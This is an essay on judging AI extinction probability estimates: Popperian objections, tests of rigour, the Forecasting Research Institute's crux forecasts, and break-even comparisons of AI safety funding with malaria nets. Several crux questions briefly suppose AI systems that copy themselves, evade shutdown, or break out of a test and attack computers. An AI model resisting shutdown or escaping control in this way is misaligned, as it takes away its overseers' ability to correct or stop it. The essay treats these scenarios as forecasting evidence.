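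### The case for giving no probability

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host a podcast together, argue in Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024) that a researcher should leave out the probability and let people criticise her explanation. They draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that knowledge grows when people propose ideas and look for mistakes in them.

Masrani objects to probabilities that have no data behind them, but not to probability as such, since he researches Bayesian methods in machine learning. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord starts from the expert community's view that AI has roughly a one in two chance of outperforming people at almost every task in the coming century. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too, and that the chance is 0.00001 percent. A third expert then shouts that it is over a thousand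 times greater than a half, which is impossible. Nobody learns anything from this exchange because none of them has given a reason.

This is a good objection to a bare number but a weaker one against Joseph Carlsmith's estimate, which comes with reasons for each step that a reader can criticise in the way Masrani recommends. Without the numbers, a reader could still criticise the reasons, but she wouldn't know how much weight Carlsmith put on each.

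Popper made the more radical argument that we can't predict the course of history, because it depends on future discoveries and we can't know in advance what those will be. Masrani, in *Probabilities Without Measurements*, says that this also rules out statements such as "there is a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI", because nobody can assign probabilities to ideas that no one has had yet. He allows conditional predictions ("if this happens, then that will") and forecasts of comets and volcanic eruptions, which don't depend on what people discover.

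Popper's argument seems to rule out even sensible predictions. GiveWell assumes that nobody will make malaria nets obsolete within the next three years. This is a sensible prediction about future knowledge, even though GiveWell can't list everything scientists might invent. We can have reason to think a discovery unlikely without knowing what it would be. Popper's argument is still a reason to trust a forecast less when more discoveries could affect it, and a forecast about AI in 2100 must be among the most exposed.

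Masrani thinks people can make decisions well without such forecasts. Alexander imagined a president who hears that a flying saucer is about to land. He argues that if the president alerts the army but not the banana plantations, the president must think the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. Masrani replies that the president needs no probabilities. He can think of several options, look for objections to each, ask his advisers for more, and choose the option that survives. He would immediately reject alerting the plantations because it would achieve nothing.

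This method encourages people to think of new options. When a friend asked Masrani whether to quit his job, they discussed whether the friend could go part-time, take leave or change whatever was bothering him, rather than comparing the expected value of quitting with that of staying.

Refusing to give a number doesn't commit Masrani to ignoring the danger, either. His first idea was to do nothing about AI risk, and he says that Alexander and others successfully criticised it. He now thinks that spending time and money on the problem is the easiest decision to defend. But this doesn't tell a donor how much to spend. Both malaria nets and AI safety can survive criticism, and when several options survive, Masrani advises criticising them until only one does. A donor with $276 million may instead want to divide it between them, and then she has to judge how much each should get.

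Mauricio, who exchanged public letters with Masrani, argues that if the second-best explanation of what is happening implies that we are in serious danger, it would be reckless to act only on the best one. Masrani answers that we can't average explanations, since nobody gets better physics by averaging quantum mechanics and general relativity. That is true, but Mauricio's argument doesn't require averaging. A doctor may think that a patient's chest pain is probably a pulled muscle and still order a heart test. She considers what each diagnosis would mean for the patient and how seriously to take the less likely one, without combining them into a third.

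Masrani makes a better point about calibration. If 80 percent of the things Alexander calls 80 percent likely turn out to be true, we have learned something about Alexander rather than about the future. We could have learned the same thing by asking him a few hundred pub quiz questions and how sure he was of each answer. But how well calibrated Alexander is may be exactly what someone needs to know when deciding whether to rely on his next forecast, provided that the next question is enough like the earlier ones.

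theviolethour, in *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, says what "enough like" would require. The forecasters would have to be well calibrated on near-term questions. We would have to understand what they do that makes them so, and have reason to think that the distant events work in a similar way. Wars between countries come close to meeting these conditions, because what drove leaders to war before will probably do so again. The blogger sees no comparable reason to trust most forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive.

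On this view, whether to give a number depends on how well you understand the situation. A poker player who knows the rules and the deck does better by working out the odds. Someone who has never heard of card games should start by asking what everyone is doing. theviolethour suspects that many arguments about AI are still at that stage, and that exchanging percentages makes this harder to see. Several reviewers of Carlsmith's report, for example, disputed his framing of the steps as well as their probabilities. A reader who rejects the framing can still be persuaded to fill in six probabilities, and her answer will look like a slightly different estimate of the same thing.

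Mauricio thinks much of this use of subjective probabilities is fine, but in *Human Decision Making* concedes to Masrani that people often rely on poorly supported probabilities as if they were well supported, and promises to pay more attention to how people arrive at them. The researcher can help the reporter do the same. If she says "about 3 percent", she can add that she has no data on the later steps, that she would say 10 percent if companies kept failing to control their models, and that a colleague she respects thinks the question makes no sense.

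## How to tell a rough estimate from a vibe

A reader can't check the AI researcher's estimate if she says only "about 3 percent," but can begin to if she adds that she would say 10 percent if companies kept failing to control their models. The six tests in this table help tell a rough estimate, which has stated reasons and named evidence behind it, from a vibe, which has neither.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
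|---|---|---|
| The forecaster specifies the event | "AI causes the population to fall below 5,000 before 2100" | "Doom" |
| She writes down how she got the number | A reader can follow the steps from her reasons to the figure | She offers only a feeling or her reputation |
| Her parts agree with the whole | Her figures for shorter periods and single steps fit the total | She rejects what her own total implies |
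| Someone else can rerun it | A critic can change one input and get a new answer | A critic can only replace the whole number |
| She named evidence that would move it | "I'd go from 3 to 10 percent if this happened by 2030" | She explains every event afterwards as what she expected |
| Her stated uncertainty matches her method | A wide range for a chain of guesses | "18.7 percent", from a chain of guesses |

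None of these tests requires data from past cases. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risk in public, compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large trials to rely on either. The article argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise, disputed probabilities from expert judgement, and that AI differs from engineering only in degree. The difference is still large, because the engineers could point to damaged seals from earlier flights.

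### The event and the derivation

A forecaster has specified an event well enough if two people who disagree about its probability would agree on whether it had happened. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute project with concerned and sceptical participants. It defines an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or the world's yearly output stays below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Nobody could confirm such a collapse until that time had passed, but participants knew that a disaster followed by a recovery didn't count.

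The institute found short-term events harder to pin down. On whether METR or a similar group will find that AI models can copy themselves and avoid being switched off, a participant the report calls Wesley said the answer depended massively on what counts as resisting shutdown.

Toby Ord's estimate of AI risk in *The Precipice* is partly derived. He gives a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He starts from a chance of about one in two that someone builds AI that outperforms people at almost every task. If the catastrophe requires such AI, his estimate implies a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe once it exists. Ord argues at length that this danger is real, but he doesn't show why the arguments lead to 1 in 5 rather than 1 in 50, so readers have to trust his judgment on that step.

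### Parts that agree with the whole

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance of extinction between the end of 2026 and the end of 2100, which is 74 years. If the risk r is the same every year, then

(1 − r)⁷⁴ = 0.8

and r is about 0.3 percent. That adds up to 1.2 percent over the next four years and 3 percent over the next ten.

We can now ask her whether she believes the 1.2 percent. If she does, she has made a second forecast, which we can compare with others, such as the superforecasters' one in a million for 2030. If she thinks 1.2 percent is absurdly high, she has to say when the risk rises. She might answer that AI will become dangerous around 2040, and that by 2050 we will either be dead or have made it safe. The whole 20 percent then falls within ten years, at about 2.2 percent a year. This forecast is much more useful because it also implies that if we reach 2050 unharmed,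 she should think the danger has passed. If she can't say when the risk rises, she probably didn't have a period in mind when she chose 20 percent.

The same calculation works for short periods. If the yearly risk stayed constant, Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent within ten years would mean more than 54 percent by the end of 2100. He may think the next decade is unusually dangerous, and a reader needs to know whether he does before comparing his figure with one for 2100. Ord's 1 in 10 covers a full century, so it averages about 0.1 percent a year, which is roughly a third, not half, of the yearly risk implied by a 20 percent estimate for 2100.

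The institute asked its 22 participants when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, which fits a high risk before 2100. The sceptics' median answer was 2450. Yet the sceptics agreed that AI will probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, so they seem to expect us to stay in charge for about 350 years after that. The two beliefs don't contradict each other. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. But Rosenberg and colleagues list the 350-year gap among the things they would still like to explain.

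We can also check whether a forecaster's figures for separate dangers fit the total. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6. His largest components are 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for dangers nobody has foreseen and 1 in 50 for other dangers that people create. He adds 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 17.8 percent. His total of 1 in 6 is 16.7 percent, so his figures fit together about as closely as rounded figures can.

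Because the way a forecaster sets up a chain can favour one conclusion, she can also check her answer by making two lists, one of what must go wrong for humanity to die out and one of what must go right for it to survive. If the two chances don't add up to 100 percent, at least one of the lists is wrong. (One of the concerned participants, Teshi, noticed that the sceptics tended to make only the first list and the concerned group only the second.)

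### Inputs that other people can change

*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes how a reader can adapt someone else's estimate. If a forecaster called Jane has broken a question into parts, you can keep her structure, put in your own probabilities and recalculate the result. This is easier than building your own model, because most people find it easier to correct a mistake than to start from a blank page. Jane may also have included a question you hadn't thought of.

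Joseph Carlsmith's chain of six steps lets you change one number and see how much the result changes, and so does GiveWell's calculation for malaria nets. GiveWell guessed that people in Ituri use 62 percent of their nets. If you think 50 percent is more likely and use that instead, the estimated cost per life saved rises from $3,700 to about $4,600.

An estimate is harder to rerun if you reject its structure. Someone who thinks AI will erode human control through thousands of small decisions may find no step in Carlsmith's chain where that belief belongs. She can still point out that it's missing and say which steps she would remove. If a forecaster gives only a figure of 20 percent, she can't tell whether they disagree about how fast AI will improve, how easy it is to control, or what "doom" means.

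### Evidence named beforehand

A forecaster who says how an event would change her estimate also commits herself to a change if the event doesn't happen. The researcher gives 3 percent now and 10 percent if companies keep failing to control their models. Suppose she gives that failure a 20 percent chance. To average 3 percent overall, her estimate must fall to 1.25 percent if it doesn't happen. She also can't give the failure a 40 percent chance, because 40 percent of 10 is already 4 percent, more than her total. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 of their participants' conditional forecasts, about 2 percent, for being logically incoherent.

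The 22 participants spent eight weeks looking for events like this, which the institute calls cruxes. Each participant estimated how likely an event was to happen by 2030 and what the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 would be if it did. The table shows some of the median answers. For comparison, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk at the start of the project was 25 percent and the sceptics' was 0.1 percent.

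| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Companies' yearly investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% |
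| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| AI, acting by itself, changes or heavily influences the result of a democratic election | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% |
| AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
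| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year or more | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may come from different people, and small differences from the starting medians mean little.)

A theoretical solution to alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals we intend, would nearly end the concerned group's worries but would not change the sceptics' views. The sceptics wanted demonstrations, and an AI that swung an election would change their views as much as the METR finding would.

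The METR question brought more pairs of opponents closer together than any other question. In one pair, a sceptic called Blake started at 0.2 percent and a concerned participant called Yael started at 22.9 percent. Oddly, they would disagree more if METR found the abilities, because Yael would go up to 30.5 percent and Blake would hardly move. If METR didn't find them by the deadline, Yael would come down to 19.4 percent. Both thought this outcome more likely, so on average they expected the answer to reduce their disagreement by about one percentage point.

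Other concerned participants weren't sure whether finding the abilities would raise or lower their estimates. It would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, but also that testers were good enough to notice and that governments might respond. Some thought these considerations would cancel out, which may be why the concerned group's median in the table is still 25 percent. That is a reasonable view, but a forecaster who holds it should say so before the event. Otherwise, whichever way her estimate moves, she can claim she would always have reacted that way.

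The exact wording matters when something alarming happens. If AI agents break out of a test and attack another company's computers, that is evidence about whether they can escape control. But it doesn't settle the METR question, which requires an evaluator to conclude that the leading models have all three abilities when they operate "in the wild". A sceptic who stays at 0.1 percent after such an incident hasn't broken her word, but a reader could fairly ask her how close the incident came to meeting that condition.

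Some events that get a lot of attention wouldn't have changed the median participant's estimate in either group. These included AI systems writing five of the most popular phone apps and five respectable academic reviews, and the US government requiring tests before companies release AI systems. If one of these participants later cited such an event as the reason for a new estimate, we would know that they hadn't anticipated their own reaction.

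### What the most informative questions have in common

The institute ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate. A question about a shocking event scores low if she thinks the event is almost impossible, and so does a question about a likely event that would barely change her estimate. The institute compared each score with the highest possible one, which would go to a question that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. For at least half the people in each group, the best question scored at least 5 to 10 percent of that maximum. For example, suppose a forecaster starts at 25 percent and sees a 20 percent chance that the answer to a question will be "yes". If a "yes" would lower her estimate to about 6 percent and a "no" would raise it to about 30 percent, the question scores 5 percent of the maximum.

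For each group as a whole, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the participants would take a change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. That makes sense, but it only partly passes the test. If a forecaster says she would follow her colleagues, and they say they would follow theirs, nobody has named any evidence about AI, and a reader still needs to know what would change the colleagues' minds.

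The institute looked for better questions in a second project. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters, who each named events that would significantly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. They could also say what they would look for next if an event happened, so the questions formed a tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much the answer to each one would change their own estimate of the risk.

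The best question, with 6.3 percent of the crystal ball's value, was whether AI will cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and people will fail to respond effectively. The next best, at 3.6 percent, was whether AI systems will take away some people's ordinary freedoms by 2030, for instance through asset freezes that affect at least 1 percent of a country's population for over a year, or by keeping at least 5 percent of its adult citizens from voting in a national election.

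The questions people usually argue about score even lower. McCaslin and colleagues took ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites, and the best scored less than 0.3 percent. One of the ten was the well-known bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor about whether a computer will pass the Turing test. Among questions that will have an answer by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The factor of nine could easily be too high or too low, because it comes from only eight forecasters, all fairly sceptical about the risk. But the result suggests that a forecaster can follow AI news closely for years without learning much that should change her estimate.

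In *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of questions on the public forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can now give a probability for extinction from AI and for four of the most informative events. They can then say how likely they would think extinction is if each event did or didn't happen.

### Whether people move as they said they would

Saying how you would react to an event is easier than predicting your reaction correctly. The concerned participants twice considered how likely existential catastrophe would be if AIs killed increasing numbers of people. When they spent about ten minutes on the question, their median answer was 37 percent, well above where they had started. When they spent about an hour, it was 17 percent, below where they had started, and individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent. If an hour's thought can reverse the direction of the change, we shouldn't expect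 the stated figures to be exact.

The project ran in April and May 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, and this timing also created an unplanned test. The concerned group mostly hadn't expected new policies to change their estimates much. Then politicians and the public began to pay attention to AI risk, and six of the eleven lowered their estimates. Three of the six said the policy response was the reason, including one who went from 60 percent to 30. The group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12.

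Halving an estimate because governments have started to take a danger seriously is sensible. These participants deserve some credit for changing their estimates at all, since someone who was only expressing an attitude could have kept the same number. But they changed them for a reason they had told the researchers wouldn't matter much. So when someone names the evidence that would change her estimate, it's a good sign that she is willing to change it, but it doesn't reliably predict by how much.

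### Confidence that fits the method

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser distinguish three things that people mix together when they say how confident they are in a probability: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable people's opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate.

For a fair coin, the evidence is good, everyone agrees on 50 percent, and nothing we learn before the toss is likely to change that. A forecaster who gives a bill a 50 percent chance of passing may have equally good evidence, but a vote count tomorrow could take her to 95 percent. The same probability can therefore come with different levels of confidence. A forecaster can say in a few sentences how good the evidence is, how much people agree, and how likely the estimate is to change, which tells a reader more than "low confidence"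 would.

For extinction from AI, the evidence on the later steps is weak and opinions vary enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI, while the sceptics finished at 0.12 percent. The institute's participants couldn't find any question about the years to 2030 that would settle much of their disagreement, so new information probably won't change most of these estimates much for some years, even though they rest on so little evidence.

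Anyone with a very high or very low estimate has to be almost sure that a group of informed people has made a mistake. Suppose a sceptic's overall estimate is 0.12 percent, but she allows that the concerned group's 20 percent might be right. She can give that possibility at most a 0.6 percent chance, because 0.6 percent of 20 percent is 0.12 percent. Someone at 99 percent can give the 20 percent figure at most a 1.25 percent chance of being right, even if he is otherwise certain of catastrophe.

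Readers disagreed about whether a sceptic is entitled to be that sure. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that such an argument isn't good enough. Another pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on argument, because the historical record is evidence against the prediction.

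A history of failed predictions is a good reason to doubt an argument, but only a very consistent history would justify odds of more than 150 to 1 against it.

### Four numbers compared

The next table applies the tests to four figures as people usually quote them: Scott Alexander's own p(doom) of about 20 percent, Ord's 1 in 10, Carlsmith's 5 percent and GiveWell's $3,700 per life saved in Ituri.

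| Test | Alexander | Ord | Carlsmith | GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified event | No, "doom" has no fixed meaning or date | Yes | Yes, with six defined steps by 2070 | Yes |
| Written derivation | No | Half of it | Yes | Yes |
| Parts agree with the whole | Nothing to compare | Yes | Yes for 5%, unclear for his later "more than 10%" | Yes |
| Others can rerun it | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
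| Evidence named beforehand | No | Little | Partly | Partly |
| Uncertainty matches the method | Only "about" | Partly, a factor of three either way | Yes, about 1 to 40% | Mostly, with judged ranges |

A reader could piece together reasons for Alexander's 20 percent from his many essays on AI, but the number usually appears without them, and then it is a vibe. It still expresses how worried he is more precisely than "unlikely" would, which is what he says a number should do. He could turn it into a rough estimate by saying what would have to happen, by when, and what would change his estimate to 10 or 40 percent.

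Ord falls in between. He says each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means roughly 3 to 30 percent. Giving that range is more candid than giving a bare 1 in 10, but it is narrower than Carlsmith's, and Carlsmith explains more of his reasoning.

GiveWell does best. It has said what would show that its guess about net use in Ituri was wrong, and anyone can work out how that would change the cost per life saved, but it hasn't done the same for most of its other inputs. Carlsmith comes closer to GiveWell than the contrast between trials and guesswork would suggest. His main weakness is that he gives reasons for and against each step without saying how much particular events would change his estimates.

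### Open to correction, but not necessarily accurate

A forecaster can pass most of these tests and still be badly wrong. Ron Fouchier specified the event and listed every factor in his calculation, but his estimate of less than once in 33 billion years was probably far too low.

She can also cheat by choosing 20 percent first, then writing down six steps and giving each about 76 percent. One way to catch this is to persuade her that one step deserves only 40 percent, which would lower her total to about 10 percent. If she accepts the new total, her estimate depended at least partly on the steps, but if she raises the other five until she is back at 20 percent, she had chosen the total in advance.

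Mistakes are easier to find in an estimate that passes these tests. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby could say which of Fouchier's factors they rejected, and how far off they thought each one was, because he had published the factors separately. Nobody could have done that if he had only said the risk was negligible.

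## How to use a rough estimate in a decision

A donor may have to act before anyone has found the mistakes in an estimate. She can begin by asking which probabilities would change her choice, a method economists call break-even analysis. If every believable figure leads to the same choice, she can stop arguing about the figure.

Alexander's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) gives an easy case. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours worked out that an average doctor gives her patients about 4 extra years of healthy life for each year she works. If she gave a tenth of a $150,000 salary to very effective charities, the money would buy about 300 such years. The first figure is hard to estimate, but the true figure would have to be 75 times as large for her work to do as much good as her donation. Alexander went over the numbers and found it very hard to reach a different conclusion.

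Extinction from AI is a harder case because the break-even probability falls in the middle of the disputed range.

### Where nets and AI safety tie

Suppose a donor has $1 billion. Coefficient Giving (2026), which paid for most of the $276 million grant for nets in the Congo, has allocated that much to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. At $5,000 per life, a round figure close to GiveWell's estimates, $1 billion spent on nets would save 200,000 people.

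Now suppose that spending the money on AI safety would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a thousandth of itself, so that a 20 percent risk fell to 19.98 percent. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

8.2 billion × risk × 1/1,000

At 20 percent that comes to 1.64 million lives, or $610 each. The table gives the cost for other forecasts, and for a programme that is ten times less effective. (The programme is imaginary, and the calculations are new.)

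| Chance of extinction from AI | Cost per life if the risk falls by a thousandth | Cost per life if it falls by a ten-thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, the popular figure | $610 | $6,100 |
| 3%, the XPT's AI experts | $4,100 | $41,000 |
| 0.38%, the XPT's superforecasters | $32,000 | $320,000 |
| 1 in 30 million, the public when asked for odds | $3.7 billion | $37 billion |
| **Risk at which AI safety ties with nets** | **2.4%** | **24%** |

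In the middle column, AI safety beats nets at both 10 and 20 percent, so the donor doesn't need to know which is right. Her choice depends on whether she believes the AI experts or the superforecasters, because their medians fall on either side of the 2.4 percent break-even point. The exact cost of nets matters much less. Using GiveWell's $3,700 for Ituri would move the break-even point to 3.3 percent, and its general figure of $5,500 would move it to 2.2 percent.

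The calculation is crude. It treats extinction as if it would happen soon, even though many people alive today would die of other causes before 2100. It also leaves out everyone not yet born.

### A government's break-even point

The break-even probability also depends on what else the money could do. The economist Chad Jones values an American life at $10 million, so a typical person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying. A government that used this value, and counted only its own 340 million or so citizens, should spend the $1 billion on AI safety if the risk is above about 0.03 percent. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is more than ten times that threshold, though still far below the donor's.

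Shulman and Thornley rely on this kind of margin in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They say their risk estimates needn't be very accurate, because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. They estimate, starting mostly from Toby Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, that an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

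Most readers would doubt Ord's 10 percent for AI before the other inputs. Replacing it with the superforecasters' 0.38 percent lowers an American's risk only to about 0.5 percent. So someone who thinks the AI figure is garbage but accepts the figures for pandemics and nuclear war could still agree that the government should spend more on preventing catastrophes in general. She would just want to spend the money on different things.

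### How much the money reduces the risk

Everything in the table depends on a second guess, the share of the risk that $1 billion removes. If that share is a ten-thousandth, even someone who believes the 20 percent figure should buy nets. If it is a hundredth, the break-even probability falls to 0.24 percent, and the superforecasters' figure is high enough to favour AI safety. A tenfold error in the share changes the result as much as a tenfold error in the probability.

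People also state this input in two ways. A 20 percent reduction can be relative, such as a fall from 10 percent to 8 percent, or absolute, such as a fall from 30 percent to 10 percent (Thorstad 2023, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*). Timothy Gowers got his eight million lives from an absolute reduction of 0.1 percent. A relative reduction of 0.1 percent would save 1.6 million lives if the risk is 20 percent and only about 31,000 if it is 0.38 percent.

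There is even less evidence for this number than for the probability of extinction. Nobody can test it the way researchers tested nets. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which the charity adviser SoGive commissioned, rates randomized trials of such work as "Impossible" and natural experiments as "Unlikely". Forecasting tournaments don't help much either, because the XPT's medians don't show how much a donor's money would lower the risk.

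Published guesses about how effectively spending reduces existential risk vary widely. Thorstad describes a study of biological risks in which Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed that $250 billion would cut the risk by 1 percent of its current level. If money worked equally well against a 20 percent risk from AI, saving a life would cost about $15,000. In a talk on AI risk, Anna Salamon estimated that research would save eight lives per dollar, or 12.5 cents per life.

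These two costs differ by a factor of more than 100,000, while the AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates differ by a factor of eight. Part of the gap in costs may be real, since the risks aren't the same and the first few researchers in a field may achieve more per dollar than a huge programme. But Salamon's rate can't hold for large sums, because at eight lives per dollar, $1 billion would save the whole human race.

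Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to account for uncertainty about both the size of the risk and how well spending reduces it. In his main model the risk is around 1 percent, and with his middle values the first dollar of safety spending yields about three dollars of benefit. If the risk were five times smaller, or spending five times less effective, the best amount to spend would be zero. He then ran 10 million simulations with varying inputs. On average, the best amount was 8 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero.

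The average depends heavily on how Jones chose the values for effectiveness, which he defined as the share of the removable risk that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate. He drew the values evenly from 0 to 99 percent, so only about 1 percent of the simulations had an effectiveness below 1 percent. Someone who suspects that money can do almost nothing about the problem would give such low values far more weight and get a much lower average.

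Jones acknowledges this gap and ends by asking what evidence there is that spending on safety works. According to Stanford GSB (2026), he can't give the exact right amount but thinks it is far more than anyone spends now, and at least 1 percent of American GDP, or over $310 billion a year. That conclusion is reasonable given his model, but it is only as reliable as his assumption about how effective the spending would be.

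The effect of the spending can also be negative. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, once argued that one AI safety group's approach was dangerous and that giving it more money could do harm. If he was right, a higher risk of extinction would have made a donation to that group worse. A donor who has spent weeks choosing between estimates of 3 and 20 percent might do better to examine the charity's work.

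### Counting people who aren't born yet

A donor might try to avoid these difficulties by including future generations. Thorstad discusses a scenario from Nick Bostrom in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives in total. If extinction would prevent that many lives, the $1 billion programme does better than nets at any risk above 1 in 50 million, so even the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million is high enough.

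But those people will live only if humanity also survives every later century. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, we would need to keep the risk in each century below two in a million. If the risk stays at 20 percent per century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries. A high estimate of the risk therefore makes the danger more urgent, but it also means there are far fewer future lives to save.

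Thorstad shows how much the value of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion in spending depends on the future risk of extinction. In their most favourable model, each year of life saved costs between 12.5 cents and $5. When he includes a constant 20 percent risk of extinction per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, compared with about $100 for GiveWell's best programmes. The spending regains its enormous advantage only if we assume that the risk will soon fall and stay low, which Thorstad doubts.

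### Pulling a noisy estimate towards the average

Karnofsky thinks a donor shouldn't take the result of a rough calculation literally, even if it is unbiased (as likely to be too high as too low). In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The second is the safer choice, because three good reviews could easily be a fluke.

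The website BeerAdvocate dealt with this problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scored 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scored 4.70. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what you believe about beers in general before you learn anything about a particular one.

Karnofsky wants donors to treat charities the same way. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution, the adjusted value is an average of the two, weighted by how precise each is:

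adjusted value = (m₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁²) ÷ (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

Here m₀ and s₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, and m₁ and s₁ are the estimate and the standard deviation of its error. (Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell.)

For example, we can measure the good a charity does per dollar in powers of ten, so that 0 means as much as a typical charity, 1 means ten times as much and 3 means a thousand times as much. The prior might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which puts about two-thirds of charities within a factor of three of the typical one.

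- Nets have an estimate of 1, with an error of 0.2. The adjusted value is 25 ÷ 29, or 0.86, which is about seven times as good as a typical charity.
- A charity that works on extinction risk has an estimate of 3, with an error of 2. The adjusted value is 0.75 ÷ 4.25, or 0.18, which is only 1.5 times as good.

Before the adjustment, the risk charity looked a hundred times better than nets. Afterwards it looks about five times worse, because an error of 2 means the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

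Karnofsky applies the same idea to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. Even if you think the threat has only a 0.01 percent chance of being real, you might still pay, since the stranger can always threaten more people. But suppose a claimed benefit of X, measured in standard deviations of the prior, comes with an error as large as X. With a prior mean of 0, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the stranger does worse by exaggerating.

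### Whether the prior is any better

In a comment on GiveWell's post, Toby Ord accepted that estimates need this kind of adjustment. He wrote that if someone scores 150 on one IQ test, you should expect a lower score on the next. But we know how IQ scores are distributed, and Ord doubted that a normal distribution fits claims about rare catastrophes.

Another reader, David Barry, showed how much the result depends on the spread of the prior. He took a published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it was about as good as the best 5 percent of charities working on the same disease. The typical charity then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95 percent of those charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ by a factor of only ten.

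The longest reply is Kaas (2013), *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid for the paper and had an interest in its conclusion, because the institute works on AI risk. Kaas points out that whoever made the estimate may already have lowered it because it looked too good to be true. A donor who then lowers it again counts the same doubt twice.

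He also thinks Karnofsky's examples need an absurdly confident prior. In one, the estimate is ten standard deviations above the mean, where the prior is about 10²² times lower than at its centre. Kaas quotes Carl Shulman, who noted that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity in rich ones. A normal prior can make such a programme look almost impossible even though it exists.

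A prior in powers of ten avoids the worst of this, but Kaas notes a complication. The 0.18 in the example above is the middle of the possible values. A donor who wants to save the most lives on average needs the mean, which can be much higher, as it was for the town with two kinds of house. The table shows the example recalculated both ways, with the original prior and with one that has twice the standard deviation. Each figure is a multiple of what a typical charity achieves.

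| Standard deviation of the prior | Nets, middle value | Risk charity, middle value | Nets, mean | Risk charity, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.3 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 10 | 33 |

With the wider prior, the risk charity's mean is three times that of nets. A standard deviation of 1 isn't excessive, since Barry attributed that spread to GiveWell. So the formula can favor either charity, depending on the prior's standard deviation, which the donor has to judge for herself.

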